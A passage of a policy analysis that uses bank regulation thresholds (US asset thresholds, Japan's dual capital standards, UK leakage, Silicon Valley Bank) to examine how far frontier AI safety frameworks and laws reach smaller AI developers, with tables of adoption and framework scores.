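The estimated costs are much lower than those that banks report in surveys, and Alvero and colleagues suspect that banks exaggerate to win lighter rules. But their estimate depends on how hard it is for banks to shrink. If banks could get below the threshold cheaply, for example by selling some loans before the reporting date, the same bunching would imply a lower cost, and if shrinking were harder than the model assumes, a higher one. The estimate is also net of any benefit to the bank, such as cheaper funding because investors trust a regulated bank more.

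This kind of avoidance is limited to banks near a threshold. On these estimates, only banks that would otherwise be between $10 billion and about $11 billion stay under the lower threshold, and each holds back at most $1 billion. A bank with $100 billion does not halve its size to escape the rules at $50 billion. Alvero and colleagues estimate that the wider economic loss is equivalent to a 0.02% tax on the output of firms that depend on banks. In their simulation, the largest banks gained market share under the Act because medium-sized banks held back their growth and fewer small banks opened.

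A bank that stops growing at $9.9 billion avoids stress tests, but it also stays a little smaller than it would have been, so the result is not clearly a loss for safety.

### Japan's two capital standards

Japan applied the Basel capital requirement of 8% only to banks with branches abroad. Banks with branches only in Japan needed 4%. This fitted the scope of the Basel accords, but it let a bank halve its requirement by giving up its foreign branches. *Foreign direct investment and regulatory remedies for banking crises* (Allen, Chakraborty and Watanabe, 2011) reports that 62 banks switched from international to domestic status during the Japanese banking crisis. An earlier draft, *Regulatory Remedies for Banking Crises* (2009), mentions only one that went the other way, Yasuda Trust in 2003.

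The two standards were older than Basel I, and the difference between them changed several times:

- Before Basel I, domestic banks needed capital of 4% of total assets. Banks with foreign branches needed 6%, but could count 70% of the unrealised gains on their securities towards it.
- From March 1993, banks with foreign branches had to meet the full 8% of risk-weighted assets. They could still count 45% of those gains. Domestic banks stayed on the old 4% test without risk weights.
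- In March 1998, the government extended risk weights to domestic banks but kept their minimum at 4%.
- From April 1998, a bank that fell short faced formal penalties. Until then, the requirements had served only as guidance to managers.

The penalties made the difference between the standards more important. An international bank whose ratio fell below 8% now had to submit a plan to rebuild its capital, and below 4% it faced limits on dividends and executive bonuses. For a domestic bank, the thresholds were 4% and 2%.

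Allen and colleagues give an example of a bank that could gain from switching to domestic status. It has tier 1 capital equal to 3% of its assets and tier 2 capital equal to 5%. Tier 2 includes weaker forms of capital, such as long-term subordinated debt. Basel I does not let a bank count more tier 2 than tier 1 capital, so the bank's ratio is 6% rather than 8%. As an international bank, it is two percentage points below the minimum. If it closes its foreign branches, it is two points above the domestic minimum, although it has raised no money and its loans are no safer.

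The count of 62 covers the whole crisis, so we can't use it to work out how many banks left because of the 1998 penalties. Some might have closed their foreign branches anyway, since losses at home left them with less money for expansion. But banks with more unusable tier 2 capital were more likely to switch, which suggests that the capital rules mattered. Banks that received capital from the government were less likely to switch. The 2009 draft also found that larger and better-capitalised banks switched more often, so it wasn't just the weakest banks that switched. A bank slightly short of 8% could solve its problem by switching, but a bank with almost no capital would fail the domestic test too.

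Banks' withdrawal from foreign markets left the Basel accord's aim of fair competition largely intact, because a bank that had left could no longer use its lower requirement to undercut foreign rivals there. It did more to undermine the aim of a sounder banking system, because many Japanese banks had lent heavily against property before prices collapsed, and a bank that closed its foreign branches still held those loans.

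### How to calculate leakage

As a formula, leakage (L) is:

L = rise in uncovered activity ÷ fall in covered activity

If covered lenders cut 90 million in loans and uncovered lenders add 30 million in response, L is 30 ÷ 90, or one third, and total lending falls by 60 million. If L were 1, the rule would only change who made the loans, and if it were above 1, total lending would rise.

It is difficult to tell how much of the extra lending was "in response" to the rule. Suppose the uncovered lenders would have added 20 million anyway because business was good. Only 10 million is then a response to the rule, and L is about 11%. A researcher who compared lending before and after the rule would get three times that figure. The same comparison can miss leakage completely in a recession, when both groups may lend less.

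### British capital requirements and foreign branches

Britain's bank rules before the financial crisis happened to create good conditions for measuring leakage. The regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), set a separate minimum capital ratio for each bank and revised it from time to time. The minimums ranged from 8% to 23% of risk-weighted assets and averaged 10.8%. They applied to British banks and to foreign banks' British subsidiaries, which are separate companies, but not to foreign banks' British branches. A branch is legally part of its parent and answers to the parent's home regulator, which typically required 8%.

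In *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) studied 104 regulated banks and 173 foreign branches between 1998 and 2007. They looked only at loans to non-financial businesses.

When the FSA raised a bank's minimum capital requirement by one percentage point, the growth of its lending fell by a total of between 5.7 and 8 percentage points. Banks did not appear to raise more capital in response, so they adjusted almost entirely through their assets and spare capital.

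This result would be misleading if the FSA had raised requirements for banks whose loans were going bad, because those banks might have cut lending anyway. But the FSA seems to have based its decisions mainly on a bank's organisation, systems and reporting. Changes in write-offs, the loans a bank gives up on, did not predict changes in its requirement, and controlling for them hardly affected the main estimate. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence does not rule out the problem entirely.

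They then built a comparison group for each foreign branch. If a branch made 70% of its loans to manufacturers and 30% to hotels, the comparison would be regulated banks' lending to those two industries in the same proportions. To isolate cuts caused by regulation, they used only the part of the change in regulated lending that changes in capital requirements could explain. This method, called instrumental variables, works if the FSA's decisions about one bank affected a foreign branch only through competition for borrowers. That seems reasonable, since the FSA didn't set the branch's capital.

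When regulated lending to a branch's industries fell by 1%, the branch increased its own lending by about 3%. This does not mean that leakage was 300%, because the branches were much smaller. The average branch lent £630 million and the average regulated bank £9.5 billion. The totals give a rough figure for leakage:

| | Number | Average lending | Total lending | Change | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
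| Regulated banks | 104 | £9.5 billion | £988 billion | −1% | −£9.9 billion |
| Foreign branches | 173 | £0.63 billion | £109 billion | +3% | +£3.3 billion |

Dividing 3.3 by 9.9 gives one third. Aiyar and colleagues report 32.9%.

Their calculation uses averages over the whole period and treats all branches as if they responded the same way, so the decimal place means little. They think one third is probably a lower bound, because borrowers could also turn to banks outside Britain or sell bonds. The figure may still be higher than leakage in most other countries, because London is a global financial centre and foreign branches made up most of the banks in the sample.

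The FSA also changed requirements for one bank at a time. A bank that alone faces a higher requirement is at a disadvantage to all its competitors, and may cut lending more than it would if every regulated bank faced the same increase. The share of the lost lending that foreign branches replace may also differ.

The effect on safety was milder than one might infer from the leakage figure, because another rule covered the branches that the British rule did not. For example, if a £1 million business loan with a risk weight of 100% moves from a bank with an 11% capital requirement to a branch whose parent has an 8% requirement, the minimum capital behind the loan falls from £110,000 to £80,000.

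### When mortgages move outside the banking system

Loans that move to a non-bank lender can lose more of this protection, because such lenders often don't have to meet bank capital requirements at all. *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru, 2018) found that the share of American mortgages originated by non-banks nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. Banks cut back most where new capital rules, lawsuits and other regulatory pressures affected them most, and non-banks filled part of the gap. In the paper's model, regulation accounts for about 60% of the growth of non-banks and better technology for about 30%.

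The 60% is a share of the growth in non-bank lending, not a leakage rate, which is a share of the cut in bank lending. Non-banks can also gain market share without any leakage. If banks reduce their lending from 100 million to 60 million while non-banks stay at 50 million, the non-bank share rises from 33% to 45%, but L is zero. The comparison between places is better evidence that some lending moved.

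Non-banks don't take deposits, so their failure doesn't directly threaten savers. They also sell most of these mortgages soon after making them, largely with the backing of government-supported institutions. Much of the default risk therefore falls on the government and investors instead of the lender. The remaining risk is that the lenders run out of funding in a crisis and stop making loans.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the 2018 law

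In 2018 Congress raised the threshold for the strictest supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, and let the Federal Reserve choose which rules to keep for banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Federal Reserve created the current four categories in 2019.

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. Under the old law it would have been far above the threshold. Under the new rules its parent company was in Category IV, the lightest of the four, which meant that:

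- It did not have to meet Basel III's 30-day liquidity requirement, the liquidity coverage ratio, because it had little short-term wholesale funding.
- It faced the Fed's stress test every two years instead of every year, and because of a transition period its first test was not due until 2024.
- It could leave unrealised losses on its securities out of its regulatory capital, as most American banks can.

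The bank had invested much of its customers' money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. More than 90% of its deposits were above the insured limit of $250,000. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day, about a quarter of all deposits, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

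The failure spread because other banks had similar problems. Large depositors withdrew their money from banks with many uninsured customers and large unrealised losses. Signature Bank failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank, and First Republic failed at the start of May. To stop the panic, the government guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, including the uninsured ones. It treated Silicon Valley Bank's failure as a systemic threat, even though the 2018 law had treated banks of that size as less dangerous to the system.

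Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led a review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure that the Fed published in April 2023. The Fed first blamed the bank's managers and directors for failing to control basic risks. It also blamed its own supervisors, who had 31 findings open against the bank but did not make it fix the problems quickly. Other causes it cited were the 2019 rules and a shift towards less assertive supervision. The Fed estimated that under the pre-2019 rules the bank would have had to meet the full liquidity coverage ratio, and would have been about 9% short in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023.

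Defenders of the 2018 law reply that the old rules would not have saved the bank. Even a bank that met the liquidity requirement could hardly have survived losing a quarter of its deposits in a day. The stress tests of the time assumed that interest rates would fall in a crisis, so they would have missed the danger from rising rates. Most of the unrealised losses were on bonds that the bank had said it would hold to maturity, and even the largest banks don't have to deduct such losses from their capital. Supervisors already had the power to order changes.

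These are good arguments against the claim that a wider scope would have prevented the failure, but weaker ones against the claim that it would have helped. A failed liquidity test in December would have given supervisors a specific breach to act on three months before the run. The review also found that the lighter regime had made supervisors slower to escalate problems, so scope and supervision are harder to separate than this debate makes them seem. It seems most likely that bad management caused the failure and that the narrower scope removed some chances to catch it.

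### When avoidance, leakage and contagion are large

Leakage depends on how easily borrowers can switch lenders. In Britain, foreign branches already made at least 40% of the loans in four industries, so many firms had an alternative nearby. A distant lender is a poorer substitute for a bank that knows the firm and its owners, especially when the firm is small.

Leakage is also hard to stop by closing one route. Some banking groups owned both a regulated subsidiary and an uncovered branch in Britain and could move loans between them. But in a companion study, Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) found that much of the leakage came from competition between different groups, so making each foreign group choose a single legal form would not solve the problem. They favour cooperation between regulators. Basel III takes this approach for its countercyclical buffer, the extra capital that a country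 can demand during a credit boom. When one country raises the buffer, other countries are supposed to apply it to their own banks' loans there, so that foreign branches don't gain an advantage from a lower capital requirement.

Avoidance depends on how much a bank's costs jump at the threshold. In Japan, the requirement doubled with the first foreign branch, and some banks gave up a whole line of business. In the US, the jump at $10 billion was less than half a percent of profits, and only banks within about 10% of the threshold held back their growth. (An AI developer planning a training run just above a compute threshold has a similar choice.) The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* calls the distortion from a single size test a "cliff" effect, but notes that such a test is objective and transparent.

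One remedy is to replace a single large jump in requirements with several smaller steps, as the 2019 rules did. Siedlarek and Wang (2026), in *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks*, studied the years from 2016 to 2023 and found that the new framework reduced bunching. Alvero and colleagues also found less bunching after the 2018 law, and lower estimated costs. It is hard to say how much the smaller steps contributed, because the reforms also removed requirements from many banks, which gave those banks less reason to avoid the rules. The reform that reduced avoidance also moved Silicon Valley Bank into a lighter regime, so less bunching does not by itself show that the thresholds are better placed.

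The damage from a failure below the threshold depends on whether other banks have the same weakness. If one bank with $90 billion in assets fails because of fraud, depositors elsewhere have little reason to worry. But if ten banks of that size hold the same long-term bonds and rely on the same kind of depositor, they can fail together like a single bank with $900 billion, even though each is below a $100 billion threshold. A size threshold applied to each bank separately does not account for this shared risk.

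More detailed measures don't fully solve the problem either. Regulators identify global systemically important banks with a score based on 12 indicators, including size, complexity and links to other firms. Congressional Research Service's *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation* (2017) notes that even this score has no clear point at which a bank becomes systemically important. To find a weakness that many smaller banks share, supervisors would have to collect comparable data from all of them, for example on unrealised losses and uninsured deposits. Reporting this data is a much lighter duty than meeting full Basel capital rules, and it could apply to banks well below the Basel threshold.

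## What smaller AI developers have adopted so far

Twelve smaller AI developers have promised to publish a frontier safety framework. Four have done so, two have published something narrower, and six do not appear to have published anything. The four with frameworks are Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models; Naver, a South Korean internet company; G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi; and Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to other businesses. No law required any of them to publish a framework at the time, and this kind of voluntary adoption is rare in banking.

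"Smaller" describes a developer's place in the AI field, not the size of the company. Samsung is one of the twelve, and Naver's revenue is well above the $500 million threshold in California's law.

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen organisations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that others joined on 7 February 2025, and MLex (2025) names them as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI.

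*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, commits each signatory to publishing a framework that explains how it assesses its models' risks and when it might decide not to release a model. Signatories also promised to keep risks below thresholds they set in advance, assign staff and resources to doing so, and be suitably open with outsiders.

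Signing the Seoul commitments required little of a company. CSIS counts them among the two least demanding of the nine frameworks it compared, and thinks they probably reflect negotiations with companies in the weeks before the summit. Companies like flexible commitments because these leave the important decisions to them. The signatories diverged on writing and publishing a framework, which takes more work.

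Eight of the 20 signatories are among the largest companies in AI: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, all eight have published a framework, compared with four of the other twelve. Of the remaining eight, IBM has only summarised its existing practices, Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and six have nothing on METR's list: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai).

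The table adds two large Chinese developers that did not sign, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

| Developer | What it is | Does a law require a framework? | Signed | Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | US start-up | Probably not | Seoul (2025) | 2024 |
| Naver | Large South Korean internet company | Probably not | Seoul (2024) | 2024 |
| G42 | Abu Dhabi technology group | Probably not | Seoul (2024) | 2025 |
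| Cohere | Canadian developer for businesses | Probably not | Seoul (2024), EU Code | 2025 |
| Mistral | French developer, smaller than its US rivals | Possibly, in the EU | Seoul (2024), EU Code | None public by June 2026 |
| Z.ai | Chinese developer, worth $7 billion when it listed in January 2026 | Unclear | Seoul (2024) | None public by June 2026 |
| MiniMax | Chinese developer | Unclear | Seoul (2025) | None on METR's list |
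| 01.AI | Chinese developer | Probably not | Seoul (2025) | None on METR's list |
| Inflection AI | US developer | Probably not | Seoul (2024) | None on METR's list |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Research institute in the UAE | Probably not | Seoul (2024) | None on METR's list |
| IBM | Large US technology company | Probably not | Seoul (2024), EU Code | Summary of existing practices |
| Samsung | Large South Korean electronics company | Probably not | Seoul (2024) | On-device AI only |
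| Alibaba | Large Chinese technology company | Unclear | Not Seoul | None public by June 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Chinese developer | Unclear | Not Seoul | None public by June 2026 |
| The eight largest signatories | Leading AI developers and technology companies | Probably, for most | Seoul; five signed the whole EU Code and xAI one chapter | All eight, from 2023 to 2025 |

The figures in the third column are estimates, because developers seldom disclose how much compute they use. The Z.ai valuation comes from CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. The comparison of Mistral with its rivals comes from The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026). The June 2026 entries come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of company grades from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI. METR's list is the best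 evidence for the other missing frameworks, so the table may omit a document published late in 2026.

All four small developers already appeared on an older copy of METR's list, made when xAI's framework was still a draft. xAI published its final version in August 2025, a month before California's governor signed SB 53. Magic published its policy in 2024, before it joined the Seoul commitments, so joining them cannot have prompted the policy.

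The older copy lists 11 frameworks and the newer one 12. The addition is Nvidia's, so no smaller developer joined the list in between.

### Counting what the four frameworks contain

METR looked for nine elements in each of the 12 frameworks published by December 2025. The table shows its results for the four small developers.

| Element | G42 | Magic | Naver | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Yes | Yes | No | No |
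| Protection of model weights | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Safeguards on deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conditions for halting deployment | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Conditions for halting development | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Testing that brings out a model's full abilities | Yes | No | No | No |
| Timing of tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Internal or external accountability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
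| Plans to update the framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 9 | 7 | 5 | 4 |

Five of the eight large developers have all nine elements. Amazon has eight, xAI six and Nvidia five. Size matters less than one might expect, since G42 has as many elements as Anthropic and OpenAI, and Magic has more than xAI. Cohere has the fewest of the 12 developers.

All four share the three elements that are easiest to put in writing, since a company can promise safeguards, oversight and future updates without knowing much about what its models can do. Only G42 commits to testing that brings out a model's full abilities. This is harder because a model may fail a test due to a poor prompt or missing tools, then succeed when a determined user supplies a better prompt or the right tools. Countries that adopted Basel II likewise took its simple parts far more often than its risk models.

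Some of these elements are less developed than a "yes" suggests. Magic has capability thresholds, but it called them illustrative and had not yet written the detailed tests. Naver has conditions for halting deployment but no capability thresholds to trigger them, at least by METR's definition.

The four companies also cover different risks. Magic covers cyberattacks, automated AI research, biological weapons, and models that copy themselves and operate independently. G42 covers biological weapons and cyberattacks, and one of its triggers is a model that could help someone with only introductory biology experience develop a biological weapon. Naver covers loss of control and misuse, including biochemical weapons.

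Cohere's framework focuses on malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. It leaves out nuclear and radiological risks and self-replication because Cohere considers research into them still immature. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that most frameworks focus on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, and that only a minority cover discrimination or child sexual exploitation.

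Cohere's choice is defensible for a company that sells to businesses. Insecure code could harm its customers today, while a model behind the frontier may be of little use to someone building a weapon. But its framework omits most of the catastrophic risks the Seoul commitments were about, so counting Cohere as one of four adopters overstates how much of the standard it has adopted.

All 12 companies say they will update their frameworks. METR's list shows revisions by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, but none by the four small developers or the other large ones. Meta has since issued a second version.

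### An independent rating

SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, rated the same 12 frameworks in more depth. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in established fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A bare mention of a criterion earned 10%, and a structured approach with important gaps earned 50%. Vague language such as "may consider" scored lower than a firm commitment.

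The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. Identification covers finding the risks, and analysis covers deciding how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it. Treatment covers safeguards, and governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
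| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median of all 12 | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

Three small developers, Magic, Naver and Cohere, have the lowest overall scores. They average about 10%, while the eight large developers average 22%. Magic scores lower than Nvidia (16%) even though METR found more elements in Magic's policy, so the number of elements in a policy is a poor measure of its depth.

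G42 is the exception, ranking third behind Anthropic and OpenAI. But SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose, and a framework written with an examiner's help is likely to suit that examiner's criteria. Another possible explanation, and a more encouraging one, is that a developer without a large safety team can produce a fuller framework with experienced help. METR also offers support and has drafted an example framework for "pre-frontier" AI, though it presents the draft as an illustration, not a recommendation.

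Small developers get their best scores on governance, where Naver's 18% is higher than the scores of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and G42's 38% is second only to Anthropic's. A company can copy other industries' rules about who approves a release, but methods for measuring a model's danger are still under development.

A company can score low without being careless. The criteria are the same for every company, however capable its models, and Stelling and colleagues call them an aspirational benchmark. A company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on every criterion would score only 54%. A small developer with less capable models might reasonably do less than Anthropic. To judge whether Naver's 10% is proportionate, we would need to know what its models can do.

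The scores also cover only what companies have written, so a developer can score well by making detailed promises it then breaks, or badly because its framework is short, even if its internal practices are good. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the report on test results that its framework led people to expect.

### Who signed the EU Code of Practice

Many more small developers have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but it is easy to overestimate what their signatures mean for safety. The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with duties that the AI Act already imposes.

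*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 signatories to the whole Code. Five are among the eight largest developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Three others (Cohere, IBM and Mistral) also signed the Seoul commitments. The remaining 13 are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. None of these 13 has a framework on METR's list.

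The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for every provider of a general-purpose model, while its third chapter, on safety and security, is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk. The Commission does not identify which signatories have such a model. Of the 16 smaller signatories, Mistral is probably the most likely to have one, and most or all of the others are probably below the compute threshold at which a model is presumed to have systemic risk. For example, a developer that trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens would have used about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. That is enough for the model to count as general-purpose under the Commission's guidance, but only about one-eightieth of the threshold for systemic risk.

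For such a developer, signing mainly determines how it documents its models and handles copyright. It fills in a standard form with information about the model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, it also agrees to collect only web data it can lawfully access, to respect robots.txt files and other machine-readable signals that websites use to restrict automated collection, and to give copyright holders a way to complain.

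The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) promises signatories simpler compliance and says that enforcement will focus on whether they follow the Code. Like an American community bank choosing between two capital tests, a developer can choose how to comply but must meet some requirement either way.

The safety chapter applies to a signatory only once it has a model with systemic risk, and the AI Act then binds the developer whether or not it signed. So for most small signatories, signing is at best a statement of how they would comply with a safety rule that doesn't yet apply to them. xAI signed only the safety chapter, the reverse of what suits a small developer, so it must show in some other way that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright.

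Mistral's position is less clear. If it has a systemic-risk model, the Code requires it to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework, but not to publish that framework in full. Mistral may therefore have a framework even though customers can't read one. That matters more for some products than for others. In May 2026, The Star reported that Mistral was developing a model for banks that lack access to Anthropic's Mythos, which is known for its ability to find and exploit software flaws.

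The number of signatories has not grown. Kroet (2025) reported about 26 signatories in August 2025, a few more than the Commission later listed. Companies may have merged, withdrawn or failed to confirm their signatures, and the Commission warns that new names can take time to appear on its list.

A different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, had about 190 signatories by the end of July 2026, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. It is open to companies that use generative AI as well as those that build it, and new labelling duties were about to begin. The two totals reflect how many companies each law affects more than which subject companies care about.

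### Chinese and open-weight developers

None of the three Chinese companies that signed in Seoul has a framework on METR's list. The Future of Life Institute urges Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral to publish full frameworks.

China Daily reports that 17 Chinese companies have joined another set of voluntary commitments, organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China. METR's list links to a Carnegie article on how closely Chinese commitments mirror those made in Seoul. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that 13 companies signed a separate pledge from the same alliance on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Many of the same companies may have signed both, so we can't add the two figures.

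Chinese law may also discourage voluntary adoption. A developer outside the scope of California's law may still answer to a regulator in China, and it may see little reason to write a Western-style framework as well. Rules from 2023 require providers of generative AI to remove unlawful content, adjust their models where necessary and report incidents to the authorities, though these duties mostly concern content rather than catastrophic risk.

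Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, has gone further than most Chinese companies. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) assesses severe risks from current AI models under a published framework. It shows that Chinese researchers have the methods for such assessments, but it doesn't commit any company to hold back a model.

Some Chinese companies without a framework also seem to have changed their conduct. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in autumn 2026 that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages, that Moonshot AI's Kimi models had new curbs on offensive cyber use, and that ByteDance had set up a safety department. A staged release may do more for safety than a published document. But a company might also have commercial reasons for it, and one that has promised nothing can drop the practice at its next release.

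Several of these developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so parts of a standard framework fit them badly. A promise to protect weights from theft is pointless once the weights are public, and a developer can't withdraw a copy that someone has already saved. These developers can still test a model before release and decide not to publish it, and that test matters more for them than for a developer that can add safeguards later.

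Seven outside experts graded AI developers for the Future of Life Institute, and the grades show that having a published framework is only loosely related to a developer's other safety practices. On safety frameworks, xAI received a D, Z.ai and Alibaba a D-minus, and DeepSeek and Mistral an F. Across all six subjects, Z.ai and Alibaba ranked above xAI, although xAI has a framework and they don't. The Institute says the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect their regulatory environment. Mistral came last overall despite signing the Seoul commitments and the EU Code.

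### California's law and the White House accord

There is no clear case of a company voluntarily publishing a framework under SB 53. The most natural candidates are developers above the law's compute threshold but below its revenue threshold. There may be few such companies, if any, because training a model that large is expensive.

Developers below both thresholds could also copy a document that a covered company has published, such as the Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic wrote for California's SB 53, but nobody seems to be urging them to. Anthropic supported the law partly because it spares smaller companies what it calls unnecessary burdens. A few voluntary frameworks could exist unnoticed, though, because a company can publish one on its website without mentioning SB 53.

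Covered companies were more active. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It also found that the first four had weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. A small developer that copied a leading framework in 2026 might therefore adopt a longer document with a weaker promise to stop. Magic and G42 included conditions for halting development in their frameworks, and METR's list shows no sign that either company has changed them.

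The White House accord of September 2026 did not involve small developers. The companies that signed it were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments and published a framework. The Seoul organisers had included developers from South Korea, France and the UAE, while the accord added commitments only for American companies at or near the frontier. The government may never have asked small developers to sign, so their absence is not evidence that they refused.

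### Four frameworks out of how many?

Four of twelve is a reasonable measure of how many smaller signatories kept their promise, but a poor estimate of how many small developers would adopt a framework if left alone. The twelve chose to sign, and companies that cared about safety or wanted to look responsible were probably more likely to sign.

No one knows how many developers could have signed. Four is 8% of the total if 50 developers below the thresholds might sensibly have a framework, and 2% if 200 might. Adding just the 13 companies that signed only the EU Code to the twelve Seoul signatories gives a total of 25, of which four is 16%. Some of those 13 may build models too limited to need a framework for catastrophic risks, which also makes the right total uncertain.

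Some smaller developers may also have adopted policies because they expected regulation, which would make them a poor guide to developers that never expect to be covered. Magic wrote its policy with the stated aim of releasing frontier coding models, so it may have been preparing for rules that it thought would soon apply to it. Others could have had the same motive, since the EU had adopted the AI Act by mid-2024, before most of the frameworks appeared. Lawyers now recommend this kind of preparation. The National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) tells companies that develop or deploy frontier models to check whether the law applies to them and to start building the internal controls it requires.

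The four frameworks also predate SB 53, which exempts small developers from needing one. In 2024, a small developer could still think that every serious AI company would soon need a framework. The exemption might discourage uptake, or the law might make frameworks so familiar that customers begin to expect them. The first possibility looks slightly more likely so far because no new smaller developer has appeared on METR's list, but a single count can't separate the effect of the law from a general loss of interest in AI safety after the Seoul summit.

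It is also unclear whether the four companies keep their written commitments. The Future of Life Institute assesses companies' conduct but graded none of the four. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study in which AI companies kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking and worst on protecting model weights. Three of the four companies promise to protect their weights, so an outside check matters most for that promise.

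## How requirements on frontier developers could reach smaller ones

American frontier laws require little or nothing of smaller AI developers, and few of those developers have voluntarily adopted a safety framework. A requirement on a large developer can still reach a small one through a contract, an insurance policy, a lawsuit or a test that someone else paid to develop. Contracts already do this widely, but they pass on only a small part of what the laws require. There is much less evidence for the other routes.

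### Terms for building on someone else's model

California's law requires large frontier developers to explain how they reduce catastrophic risks, and one way to reduce the risk of misuse is to restrict what customers may do. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their models through an API, a connection that lets another company's software send requests to the model. A start-up that builds a coding tool this way must accept the frontier developer's usage policy, which bans uses such as making weapons or malware, and must ensure that its own users follow it. If the start-up doesn't, the frontier developer can cut off its access, and the tool will stop working.

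The threat is serious, but the start-up has little to do, because the frontier developer tests the model for dangerous abilities and protects the weights.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on accounts they have banned, which is some evidence that they enforce their usage policies. Those reports mostly concern suspected criminals and state-linked hackers, so they are little evidence of whether ordinary start-ups follow the rules. Frontier laws may make developers enforce their policies more carefully, but the policies are older than the laws. OpenAI was already reviewing applications built on its GPT-3 model in 2020.

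The terms also apply only to the model they come with. A start-up that dislikes them can switch to an open-weight model and run it on its own machines. Some open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama models, have usage rules in their licences, but the developer cannot see what people do with their copies.

Companies that train their own models often rent the computing power, so cloud providers could set conditions too. Their contracts generally ban illegal uses, but the frontier laws give them no reason to ask about safety testing. CSIS notes that the California and New York laws put duties only on model developers, while the vetoed SB 1047 would also have bound compute providers. Providers would have had to find out whether a customer planned to train a model above the threshold. This would have done little about smaller developers, because their training runs are below that threshold.

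### What banks ask of AI vendors

Large buyers can ask a small developer for much more than a usage policy requires. Banks are a good example because they answer to their supervisors for the technology they buy. The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of financial authorities internationally. Its consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), lists 12 practices that financial institutions should follow when managing AI, the last of which covers AI from outside suppliers.

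A frontier law could change what a bank asks of all its vendors. A covered developer would publish information about its model because the law requires it. The bank would use that information to assess the model, get used to having it, and then ask every other vendor for something similar. According to the consultation report, financial institutions already rely on legally required disclosures where they exist, which is the first part of this sequence.

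It also describes what some internationally active banks ask of vendors:

- They request standard disclosures, often called "AI cards", in more or less detail depending on the risk.
- If a card is incomplete, they may want an indemnity (a promise to cover losses) or confirmation from an outside assessor, or they may test the system themselves.
- They write contract terms on matters such as cybersecurity, data retention and notice of changes, and reassess the vendor periodically.

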